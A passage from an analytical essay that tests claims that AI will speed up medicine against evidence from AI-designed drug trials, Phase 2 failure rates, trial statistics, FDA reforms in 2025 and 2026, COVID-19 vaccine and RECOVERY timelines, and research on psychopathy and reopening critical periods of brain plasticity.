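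In May 2025, Recursion dropped REC-994 along with a drug for a genetic disorder that causes tumours and another for a gut infection. It also paused a fourth drug, which began a new Phase 1 trial in April 2026. Fortune described the decision as part of cost-cutting after Recursion's merger with its rival Exscientia, while a company spokesperson called it "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger. Both may be true, and a company that is short of money may drop a drug that would have worked, so it is hard to decide how a success rate should count such drugs.

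Verge Genomics had a clearer failure with VRG50635, a drug it developed using AI to treat ALS, a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control movement die. An early trial tracked neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. Verge expected the level to fall, but it rose, and the drug missed its main efficacy goal. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists this failure among the field's high-profile setbacks. Verge has since turned from developing its own drugs to offering its AI platform to partners.

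The results of some other drugs are just as varied:

| Drug and developer | Condition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Entered trials in 2020 after less than a year of exploratory research; dropped in 2022 after Phase 1 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Safe in 91 adults over 28 days, but failed to reduce itching and inflammation enough |
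| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Dropped in Phase 1 in 2025 after two treatment-related deaths |
| IAM1363, Iambic | Cancers with the HER2 protein | Tumours shrank in 28% of patients with measurable disease |
| REC-4881, Recursion | An inherited disorder that causes bowel polyps | Median polyp burden down 43% after 13 weeks and 53% after 25 |

DSP-1181 may have been the first AI-designed drug in human trials. It finished one stage in less than a year, and researchers at the time said the industry usually needed about four and a half years for that stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a review, notes that the drug had a good safety profile and that companies drop drugs for commercial as well as medical reasons.

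### Why the advantage disappears in Phase 2

Phase 1 mostly tests how the body handles the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, trial results so far suggest that AI is good at designing molecules that the body handles well but hasn't reduced the risk of choosing the wrong target.

Suppose the target is right for 45% of the drugs that enter Phase 2, and that 80% of the molecules aimed at a right target are good enough to show it. Then 0.45 × 0.80, or 36%, of the drugs succeed, which matches the average in Sertkaya and colleagues' figures. If AI made every molecule perfect, success would rise to only 45%. If AI instead made every target right and left the molecules as they were, success would rise to 80%. Nobody knows the real split, but the pattern is the same for any split in which targets cause most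 of the failures.

In 2026, a team led by Bender reviewed the field in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* and called the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The team included Scannell, who proposed Eroom's law, and David Shaywitz. Shaywitz (2026) writes in *AI in Drug R&D* that they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage of drug development, and found that better clinical success, especially around Phase 2, had the largest effect. Yet much AI work deals with earlier stages, where researchers have more data and get quicker feedback.

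The review notes that public databases contain more than a million ligands (molecules that bind to a target) with known biological activity, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. AI could add another million ligands without adding many drugs. The review also argues that companies should judge an AI model by whether it changes decisions, such as which compound to develop or which weak project to stop. Two models with nearly the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in how well they guide these decisions.

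Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about the drug industry, questioned in response to the review whether existing cell data are usable at all. Primack and Rychlewski quote him saying that researchers don't know how to clean up and categorise the data for AI, and "we don't even know if it can be" done. If his opinion is correct, better algorithms would not quickly fix the problem.

Daphne Koller, who heads the AI drug company insitro, also thinks biology is the main obstacle. According to Shaywitz, she thinks AI has made most of its visible progress in getting from a known mechanism to a drug, and much less in getting from a disease to its mechanism. She proposes measuring more human biology, particularly how it responds to disturbances, and building models of specific diseases. Her company would benefit if others agreed. She accepts that a drug can fail in Phase 2 for other reasons, such as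 a badly run trial or not reaching enough of the right tissue, a problem that better molecules would help with.

Drug companies can choose better targets even with existing data. *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs whose targets had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to approval as drugs without it. AI could help find more such targets. But companies can already use the genetic evidence without AI, so AI would raise success rates only if it found good targets that people had missed.

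### A surplus of candidates

If AI makes good molecules cheap but doesn't find better targets, companies will probably develop many more drugs against the same few targets. Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI's long-term value, made this argument in an October 2026 essay, which *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises. Booth counted more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and more than 30 against each of at least 30 targets. AI models work best on problems similar to their training data, so they attract companies to well-studied biology.

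Booth expects these drugs to compete for safety testing, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and he expects many to prove no better than existing treatments. He thinks this will make the industry less productive for three to five years before productivity improves. As a precedent, he cites a 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey, which predicted that the human genome sequence would flood companies with unproven targets and raise failure rates and costs. Productivity did fall for years afterwards, but it had already been falling for half a century, a trend known as Eroom's law.

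The precedent is also imperfect because the genome gave companies too many unfamiliar targets, whereas Booth expects AI to give them too many molecules for familiar ones. Those molecules may well work, but the hundredth drug against a target adds little once the first few have succeeded, and if the target is wrong, all 100 fail. Booth acknowledges that patients could still benefit, because the best of 100 drugs may be better than the best of five, and competition may lower prices.

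Some evidence suggests that drug candidates are already piling up. *Uneven Frontiers*, an essay from the investment firm a16z, says the number of candidates has roughly doubled while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. Koller found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved only 37 targets, and that the number of new targets entering it each year had fallen sharply. But AI can't have caused most of this, because the pipeline grew over about a decade and AI companies supplied only a small part of it. Approvals lag behind the pipeline by seven years or more, so some of the extra candidates may yet succeed.

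Pearlman, who works in the drug industry, thinks it is a secondary problem that AI companies crowd onto the same targets. Even if they chose new ones, each drug would still need a trial to show whether it works, and the number of trial sites and patients doesn't grow with funding.

### Whether newer tools will do better

A fair defense of AI is that these drugs come from old technology. Jayatunga's results stop at the end of 2023, and a drug that had completed Phase 2 by then probably came from design work done before 2020. AlphaFold's developers did not release the version that solved most protein structures until 2021. In the 2026 conference analysis, companies took a median of 6.5 years from founding to their first Phase 1 trial.

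The newest design tools have almost no clinical record. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company set up to develop drugs using AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not tested a drug in people by the middle of the year. Its chief executive first expected trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. The "powerful AI" that Amodei describes would differ even more than these tools do from the systems that designed the drugs now in trials.

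However, better tools won't necessarily help in Phase 2. Most recent progress has been in predicting protein shapes and designing molecules, which in the example above could raise Phase 2 success only from 36% to 45%. To do much more than that, newer tools would have to help researchers choose better targets or predict which patients will respond. The reply also can't justify discounting trial results indefinitely, since there will always be newer tools than the ones used to develop the drugs in the latest trials.

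If AI mainly improves molecules, drugs against new targets will keep passing Phase 2 at about the old rate. If AI has also become better at biology, drugs designed with newer tools will pass clearly more often, even against new targets. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 40% one with reasonable confidence takes about 50 Phase 2 results, and distinguishing 50% from 40% takes about 190.

| Result | Likely date | What it would test |
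| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA decision on zasocitinib | Early 2027 | Whether a computer-designed molecule for a known target can reach patients |
| Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial | Late 2028 at the earliest | Whether one target chosen by AI was right |
| Phase 2 results for most of the AI drugs that had completed Phase 1 by 2026 | About 2029 | Whether older tools gave a moderate advantage |
| Phase 2 results for drugs whose design begins now | 2031 to 2033 | Whether newer tools choose better targets |

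The last date follows from Sertkaya and colleagues' average times. Preclinical work, Phase 1 and Phase 2 together take 75 months, or 56 if AI and faster laboratory work cut the preclinical stage to a year. A fair test would require someone to list the drugs, and record what AI did for each, before the results come in. Otherwise companies could decide which drugs were AI-designed after learning which ones worked.

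## How much of the delay comes from regulation and institutions

AI saved roughly three years at the start of rentosertib's development, but the drug's human trials will still take at least seven years. Part of that time is biological, because patients need months of treatment before anyone can see a difference. Much of the rest is spent on paperwork, negotiating, recruiting patients and waiting for official decisions, which people could in principle change.

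### Where the time goes

According to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing*, more than a year passes on average between a company's first formal meeting with the FDA about a drug and its application to test the drug in people. With ethics approval and contracts included, Phase 1 often starts two years after that meeting. The table combines these figures with others given earlier.

| Step | Time | What mostly sets it |
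| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the first application | More than a year | Rules, and companies' caution |
| The FDA's check of that application | 30 days | Rules |
| Ethics approval, contracts and setting up trial sites | Often most of another year before Phase 1, and more before later trials | Ethics boards, hospitals and companies |
| Recruiting patients | Weeks to years | Statistics (how many) and organisations (how fast) |
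| Treatment and follow-up | 12 weeks in rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, years in some others | Biology and statistics |
| The FDA's review of the results | 16 months on average | Rules and staffing |

The final review, the most visible part of regulation, takes up only 16 of the 86 months between the start of Phase 1 and approval. If the FDA approved every successful drug on the day the application arrived, the average drug would go from Phase 1 to approval about 1.2 times as fast. Regulators also decide how many trials a company must run and which outcomes count, so it is hard to separate the delay caused by regulation from the delay caused by the need for statistical evidence.

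Organisational work accounts for a good part of the cost of clinical trials. In a 2016 study of American trials, Sertkaya and colleagues found that, depending on the phase, medical procedures made up 15% to 22% of the cost, administrative staff 11% to 29%, and monitoring of trial sites 9% to 14%.

Primack and Rychlewski quote the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who expects AI to help with statistics and medical writing but not with enrolling patients at "hundreds to thousands of global sites". He is probably too pessimistic about powerful AI, which could draft a contract between a hospital and a company in minutes, although the hospital's lawyers would still have to agree to sign it.

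### Whether trials are slow because drugs barely work

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy adds unnecessary delay, but attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug, he says, extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to weigh one against the other. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how the size of a trial depends on the drug's effect:

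patients per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

The 16 comes from two conventions. A useless drug should have only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant difference in either direction, and a drug with the assumed effect should have an 80% chance. If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, a drug that lowers it by 3 points has an effect size of 0.2, and one that lowers it by 12 points has an effect size of 0.8.

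The next table applies the rule to a trial with two groups. It assumes six months to set up the trial, 20 new patients a month, a year of follow-up and ten months of review.

| Effect size | Patients per group | Months to recruit both groups | Total months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 400 | 40 | 68 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 2.5 | 30.5 |

A drug with four times the effect needs one-sixteenth as many patients, but the whole process still takes nearly half as long as it would for the weaker drug. In practice, companies open more sites for larger trials, so a bigger effect saves less time and more money than these figures suggest. Amodei's explanation therefore accounts better for the size of trials than for their length.

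A small trial is also unlikely to detect rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With 25 people on the drug, the chance is 2.5%. For long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines generally expect about 1,500 people to have taken a drug before approval, including at least 100 who took it for a year. This expectation would apply to a blood pressure drug however well it worked.

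### Osteoporosis

Amodei speculated in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better-designed drugs would cut clinical trials to about one year. Ruxandra Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which works to make trials faster and cheaper.

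Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and about 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among high-risk patients, so a Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

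This is a good argument against the claim in the interview, but a weaker one against Amodei's earlier essay, which was about the size of a drug's effect. Rat studies reliably show that a drug will work, but not that it will work much better than existing ones. If 1% of patients on the standard treatment have a fracture each year, then by the usual calculation a three-year trial would need about 23,000 people to show that a new drug prevents a fifth of those fractures, about 2,900 if it prevents half, and roughly 700 if it prevents four-fifths. Companies might return to osteoporosis if AI could find a drug that good.

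A reader commenting on the essay at Asimov Press goes further, arguing that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a new drug, nobody would need a 15-year study to establish that it works. That seems right about benefit, but less so about safety. Bisphosphonates, a common class of osteoporosis drug, had been in use for about a decade before doctors recognised that they can cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone.

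### The COVID-19 vaccines

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, days after the virus's genome was published. The first volunteer received a dose in March, the Phase 3 trial began in July, and the FDA authorised emergency use on 18 December. Faster design could have saved only a few days of those eleven months.

The companies saved time mainly by overlapping the phases of testing and running some animal studies alongside the first human trials. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so a failure would have wasted a great deal of money. No company skipped Phase 3, but the FDA accepted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, much less than it normally expects before full approval.

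The COVID-19 vaccine developers were also lucky. Earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Antibodies turned out to block the virus well, whereas four decades of work on HIV have not produced an effective vaccine. The virus also spread quickly that autumn, so Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within four months, only eight of them in the vaccinated group.

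An effect that large took very few cases to prove, so Amodei is right that large effects speed things up. If a vaccine did nothing, the chance that at most one of the first 20 cases would be in the vaccinated group is about 1 in 50,000. Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November, but a rule requiring two months of safety data delayed its application for authorisation until 20 November.

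He also claims that regulators arguably should have approved these vaccines in about two months, but that is much harder to defend. People received the two doses three or four weeks apart, so within two months regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels or on deliberately infecting volunteers. Earlier approval of the vaccines that succeeded would have saved many more lives, but CureVac's messenger RNA vaccine also produced antibodies in early trials and turned out to be only 48% effective. Even the full trials were too small to reveal the rare heart inflammation that the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines can cause, mainly in young men.

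### Britain's RECOVERY trial

The RECOVERY trial tested treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19. Its organisers at the University of Oxford enrolled the first patient in March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. They kept paperwork to a minimum, let staff at about 175 hospitals enrol patients during ordinary care, and used health records to find out who had died within 28 days.

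By mid-June, the RECOVERY trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saves lives. Within 28 days, 22.9% of patients who received it had died, compared with 25.7% of those who received usual care. That is an effect size of only about 0.07, which requires nearly 4,000 patients per group by the rule of thumb above. RECOVERY had 2,104 patients on dexamethasone and 4,321 on usual care, and produced this result in about 100 days.

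This is the best evidence that trials of treatments with weak effects don't have to be slow. Other countries had just as many patients but didn't organise them as well. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA (2021) found that only about 5% of the COVID-19 trial groups they examined worldwide belonged to randomised trials with enough patients to give a useful answer, so doctors learned little from the enormous effort they spent on the rest.

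But RECOVERY had advantages that most trials lack. Its outcome took only 28 days to measure, patients were arriving in huge numbers, and doctors already knew the risks of dexamethasone. An Alzheimer's trial organised the same way could not have produced a result in 100 days, but simpler forms, routine records and standing hospital networks would still help, especially with recruitment.

### Australia's notification scheme

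In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. The committee does the scientific review, while the regulator can inspect trials and stop unsafe ones. In the US, both an ethics board and the FDA usually have to review a first trial. Teslo says Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time, and proposes a similar system for most small-molecule drugs in the US.

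The estimate is rough because it comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. Companies also go to Australia because its government refunds a large part of small firms' research spending. The FDA's 30-day review is too short to explain the difference, and most of the gain probably comes from companies having less to prepare beforehand.

Saving a year before Phase 1 would shorten a ten-year development by only a tenth. Teslo argues more convincingly that starting early trials sooner would help researchers learn faster. These trials show how a drug behaves in people, and AI models trained mostly on cells and animals need much more of that kind of data. If researchers need several small human trials in a row to understand a disease, they save that time on every trial.

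### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as the size of a tumour, that researchers use instead of waiting for a late outcome such as death. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes the FDA's accelerated approval pathway, which has existed since 1992 and lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate that is likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

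The FDA approved imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, in May 2001, less than three years after its first human trial began. In that trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on the higher doses. The FDA based its approval on blood counts and the share of cells with the disease's abnormal chromosome. Later follow-up confirmed the benefit, and about 83% of newly diagnosed patients who started on imatinib were alive after ten years. Amodei expects AI to produce more drugs of this kind.

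Bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer shows the opposite result. In one trial, it delayed tumour growth by more than five months, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in 2008. Further trials found a much shorter delay and no sign that patients lived longer, and some patients had serious side effects. The FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in 2011, though the drug remains in use for other cancers.

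Surrogates also influence which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, which found that about 92% of blood cancer approvals relied on surrogates, compared with about half of solid tumour approvals. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

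AI could help find new surrogates. Mahajan describes companies that search patients' data for patterns, possibly too complicated for a person to interpret, that would predict the outcome of an Alzheimer's trial after a few months. But to validate a surrogate, researchers need many completed trials that measured both the early marker and the final outcome. Teslo has documented a 12-year effort to win acceptance for bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis. Competing companies held the trial data, nobody had much incentive to pay for something that everybody could then use, and the approval process was long and opaque. These problems were a bigger obstacle than the science.

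### The case for strict evidence

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. The drugs did suppress them, but when American researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Better analysis of heartbeats alone would probably not have revealed that the drugs were killing people.

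Strict testing also keeps ineffective drugs off the market. By the estimates already given, 34% to 42% of drugs fail in Phase 3 even after promising results in Phase 2. In 2017, the FDA published 22 examples of products whose Phase 3 results contradicted earlier ones. Most had failed to show a benefit, and some had turned out to be unsafe. Approving them early would have wasted patients' money and time, and might have made it harder to recruit for trials of better treatments.

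Public trust is harder to measure. In 2021, three FDA advisers resigned after the agency granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that removes a protein from the brain. Its advisers had found the evidence of benefit unconvincing.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) accepts that AI may replace some tests but argues that regulators should require a randomised trial wherever only a trial can settle the uncertainty. It recommends that reviewers see a model's training data and failure modes, and that developers test models against patients' outcomes rather than against other models. It also calls for monitoring to continue after approval, which would matter even more if large treatment effects allowed smaller trials.

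How strict drug approval should be depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. They calculated that the best figure would be 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These figures depend on how one values each kind of harm, but the gap between them makes a single standard for all diseases hard to justify.

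### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with antibody drugs, and introduced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision within one or two months. The FDA also took about a week that year to allow doctors in Philadelphia to treat a baby with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. Nobody can run a conventional trial of a drug for one patient. In February 2026, the agency proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for individualised treatments (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026).

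The same month, the FDA's leaders announced that one pivotal trial (a trial meant to support approval) plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals* explains that the older two-trial standard dated from the 1960s and guarded against lucky results. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two.

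The risk of requiring one trial instead of two depends on how many of the drugs that companies test actually work. Suppose half of them do, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. With one trial, about 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. If only a tenth of the drugs tested work, that share is 20% with one trial and less than 1% with two. Confirmatory evidence would lower the risk. A single trial is therefore reasonable if AI supplies better candidates, but much riskier if AI only makes it cheaper to test weak ones.

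The FDA's move to a default of one pivotal trial may not speed up drug development much. BioPharma Dive notes that many drugs had already reached the market with one pivotal trial, thanks to a 1997 law. The FDA's leaders predicted a "surge" in drug development, but Worst Pills, Best Pills points out that they cited no evidence for it. *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (BioCentury, 2026) also considers a surge unlikely. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy.

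In April, the FDA announced two trials that report safety signals and results to the agency as they happen, with a larger pilot to follow. In June, the US health department launched Operation TrialBlazer to win back early trials from countries such as Australia and China. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that companies often see both countries as faster and more flexible places to start.

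Delays caused by rules are hard to separate from delays caused by companies' habits. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA says some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires. It clarified the requirements on a web page and estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what is necessary. If so, some of the delay came from companies' fear of rejection and could be reduced without changing the rule.

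On 15 September, the FDA (2026) published the final design of a pilot to speed up first trials. Each company will work with an experienced research institution and submit parts of its application as they are ready, so that the agency can raise problems early. The ethics board will review the trial at the same time as the FDA instead of afterwards. Applications closed on 30 October, and the FDA hopes to choose participants by 18 December, according to Nguyen, so the pilot has no results yet. The FDA has also proposed a pilot on the use of AI in early trials. Companies and academics have asked the agency to set clearer objectives for it, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

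Even a much more ambitious reform would fall well short of a tenfold speed-up. Suppose it saved nine months before Phase 1, cut six months of contracts and site set-up from each of the three phases, and reduced the final review from 16 months to two. Average development time would fall from 117 months to 76, making it about 1.5 times as fast. If larger treatment effects and better surrogate endpoints then halved the remaining trial time, development would take 50 months, or 2.3 times as fast as now. Amodei's estimate of about a year per drug would require much larger cuts at every stage, including preclinical work.

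In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei puts more weight on regulation than he did in 2024. He says drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because the rules are based on the assumption that most candidates are ineffective or unsafe. Without reform, he says, AI will "jam or overload this system". He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity, dose and surrogate outcomes, or simulated control groups. Setting these standards early seems sensible even if his forecast is doubtful, because a method that never met them would not change how drugs are approved.

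### After approval

The COVID-19 vaccines support Amodei's view that approved medicines usually get used, since about four in five Americans had received at least one dose within two and a half years. Dexamethasone does too, since British hospitals adopted it on the day the RECOVERY trial announced its result, a month before a journal published the paper. Peer review can take many months, but it doesn't have to delay a treatment when the evidence is clear and the drug is cheap.

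Hepatitis C is a difficult case for his argument. Since 2013, doctors have had pills that cure more than 90% of patients within a few months. A course of the first new drug cost $84,000, and many American insurance programmes initially limited it to people with serious liver damage. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2023 that only about a third of people diagnosed with the infection over the previous decade had cleared it. The drugs had an enormous effect and regulators approved them quickly, but many patients still went without.

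Jankowski objects in *Amodei skipped deployment timeline* that Amodei ignores insurers' decisions and doctors' trust. Insurers can demand better evidence than the regulator required. Medicare, the US programme for older people, refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials, and its maker discontinued the drug in 2024. Looser approval rules may therefore move some of the delay from the regulator to the insurer.

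Doctors can be slow to adopt a proven drug even when it is cheap. Trials had shown by the early 1980s that beta-blockers save lives after a heart attack, yet roughly a third of eligible American patients were not getting them in 1996. Hospitals closed most of that gap over the next decade, after health plans began to measure and publish it. AI could already remind doctors about an overlooked drug, so this is one of the easier delays to shorten.

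Absorbing far more results would be harder, which was also a common worry among the researchers Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted. The supply of trial volunteers is another limit. With the average trial sizes and failure rates given earlier, and two or three trials per phase, each approved drug requires about 6,500 participants, including those in trials of drugs that fail. Fifty approvals a year require roughly 330,000 people, and 500 would require 3.3 million. If the typical effect size doubled, Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials could be a quarter as large, and 500 approvals would require about 1.2 million volunteers, still nearly four times as many as today.

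## Restructuring the adult brain as a test case

Amodei expects AI to help cure most mental illness, but he considers some conditions, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, harder because they may be built into the structure of the brain. Restructuring the brain sounds hard, he writes, but it also "seems like a task with high returns to intelligence". He suggests that AI might find a way to coax the adult brain into an earlier or more plastic state, in which experience could reshape it. He is very uncertain how possible this is, though his instinct is to be optimistic. He says he is no expert on psychiatric disease, and that his work in neuroscience was building probes to study small groups of neurons.

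Intelligence helps with some kinds of difficulty but not others. A stronger chess player solves a hard problem sooner because they can see more moves ahead, but a genius needs as many tries as anyone else to open a lock with 10,000 combinations and no clues. For Amodei to be right, restructuring a brain has to be more like the chess problem. Nobody has done it yet, but researchers have attempted several parts of it.

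### Whether psychopathy is structural

Researchers usually measure psychopathy with a checklist on which an interviewer scores 20 traits and behaviours from 0 to 2. Some items concern callousness and manipulation, and others impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Amodei cites evidence that some brain regions are smaller or less developed in psychopaths. He adds that psychopaths are believed to lack empathy from a young age, so whatever is different about their brains was probably always there.

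The evidence linking psychopathy to brain structure is much less consistent than its reputation suggests. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, collected 791 results from 38 brain-scan studies, and 64% of them were null, meaning they showed no significant link. In 45 reviews of the same research, only 9% of the results cited were null. The original studies reported 13 results for the amygdala, a region central to theories about psychopaths' emotions. Six were null, four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger one, and two were more complicated. The reviews cited amygdala results 116 times, and only three of those citations were of null results.

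This doesn't prove that psychopaths have ordinary brains. If there were no differences, about 5% of the tests should have come out positive by chance, and 36% did. Small studies also miss real differences. But journals prefer positive results, and the positive results often disagree about where the difference is. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 studies of that region, which is central to several theories of psychopathy. Of 1,573 tests, 85% were null, and the significant ones were scattered across the region. Three of its five authors had also worked on the earlier study, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

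In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, the philosopher Larsen concludes that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to brain abnormalities of any kind, and suggests that drug use, medication or head injuries could explain the scattered differences. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* concluded in 2020 that differences in emotion-related brain regions do appear to be associated with the core traits.

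In *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues (2025) compared 39 psychopathic men from three German samples with 39 other men of similar ages. The psychopathic men's brains were 1.45% smaller on average, but no small region differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Among the psychopathic men, those with higher scores for impulsive and antisocial behaviour had less volume in parts of the thalamus and brainstem. Callousness and manipulation were not significantly linked to the volume of any region after the same correction. The researchers doubted that all of these traits reflect brain damage. The two groups may have differed in intelligence and drug use, which could account for some of the difference in overall brain size.

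The evidence of a difference is better for people who have behaved antisocially since childhood. *Associations between life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour and brain structure*, which used a group representative of the general population, found that these people had a smaller cortical surface and a thinner cortex in some areas. But many antisocial people aren't psychopaths, and a hard life can itself affect the brain.

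So the impulsive side of psychopathy may have a modest structural basis, but the lack of empathy, which Amodei's example is mostly about, has no known location. The difference could lie in fine wiring that scanners can't see. Amodei could then still be right that psychopathy is structural, but researchers would have to find the difference before anyone could design a repair. Some patients may not need a repair, since a 2002 review by Randall Salekin, which Larsen cites, found little evidence that psychopaths can't be treated.

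Some intellectual disabilities make better examples because they have a known genetic cause. Rett syndrome usually results from a fault in a single gene. In 2007, Jacky Guy, Adrian Bird and colleagues switched that gene back on in adult mice that were already ill, and most of the animals' symptoms went away. A condition that looked structural was largely reversible, at least in mice. Fragile X syndrome gives less reason for hope. Drugs like mavoglurant had corrected several of its effects in mice. But in 2016, Elizabeth Berry-Kravis and colleagues reported that mavoglurant had shown no benefit over a placebo in two trials, one in 175 adults and the other in 139 adolescents.

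### What closes a critical period

The plastic state Amodei has in mind resembles what neuroscientists call a critical period, a stage of development when experience shapes part of the brain unusually strongly. *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity* traces the idea to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on cats. If a kitten has one eye closed for long enough, its visual cortex largely stops responding to that eye, even after the eye reopens. Closing an adult cat's eye does not have this effect.

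Something similar happens in children with amblyopia, or lazy eye, which affects 1% to 4% of people. The brain neglects the signals from one eye because they were poor early in life. Doctors treat it by patching the good eye, but this works less well as children get older.

Critical periods end partly because the brain applies what researchers call brakes. According to *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity*, these include:

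- perineuronal nets, meshes of sugar and protein that form around certain neurons
- signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, which discourage new growth
- a protein called Lynx1, which alters the balance between excitation and inhibition

The brakes help protect what the brain has learned. In 2009, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues dissolved the nets in the amygdalas of adult mice and then taught the animals to fear a sound. Those fear memories were much easier to erase than normal ones. That might help a patient with trauma, but other things a person learns while the brakes are off could also be easier to lose.

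Releasing the brakes on plasticity may not be enough. The essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that the developing brain may permanently prune some long-range connections. More plasticity would help an adult adjust the remaining connections but might not regrow the lost ones.

### Reopening the window in animals

The best-known attempt used an enzyme, chondroitinase ABC, that breaks down the nets. Pizzorusso and colleagues (2002), in *Reactivation of ocular dominance plasticity in the adult visual cortex*, injected it into the visual cortex of adult rats and then closed one eye. The cortex shifted towards the open eye, as it would in a young animal. More usefully, the same group reported in 2006 that after treatment, adult rats with a lazy eye from early life regained normal responses to that eye. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience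 shapes neural circuits* describes the restored plasticity as modest.

The enzyme worked less well in cats, whose visual cortex is more like ours. Vorobyov, Kwok and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Digesting Chondroitin Sulfate Proteoglycans on Plasticity*, kept one eye of each cat closed until the animal was over three months old, then reopened it and injected the enzyme into one side of the brain. The number of cells that stained for the enzyme's main target fell by 85%, which shows that the enzyme was active. Twelve treated cats completed imaging two weeks later. Responses to the reopened eye had partly recovered in the seven cats injected on the opposite side from that eye, but not in the five injected on the same side. The team concluded that the treatment had not restored enough plasticity for significant functional recovery. The result shows that removing a brake on plasticity doesn't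 by itself repair a circuit, though two weeks with both eyes open may have been too short or provided too little training.

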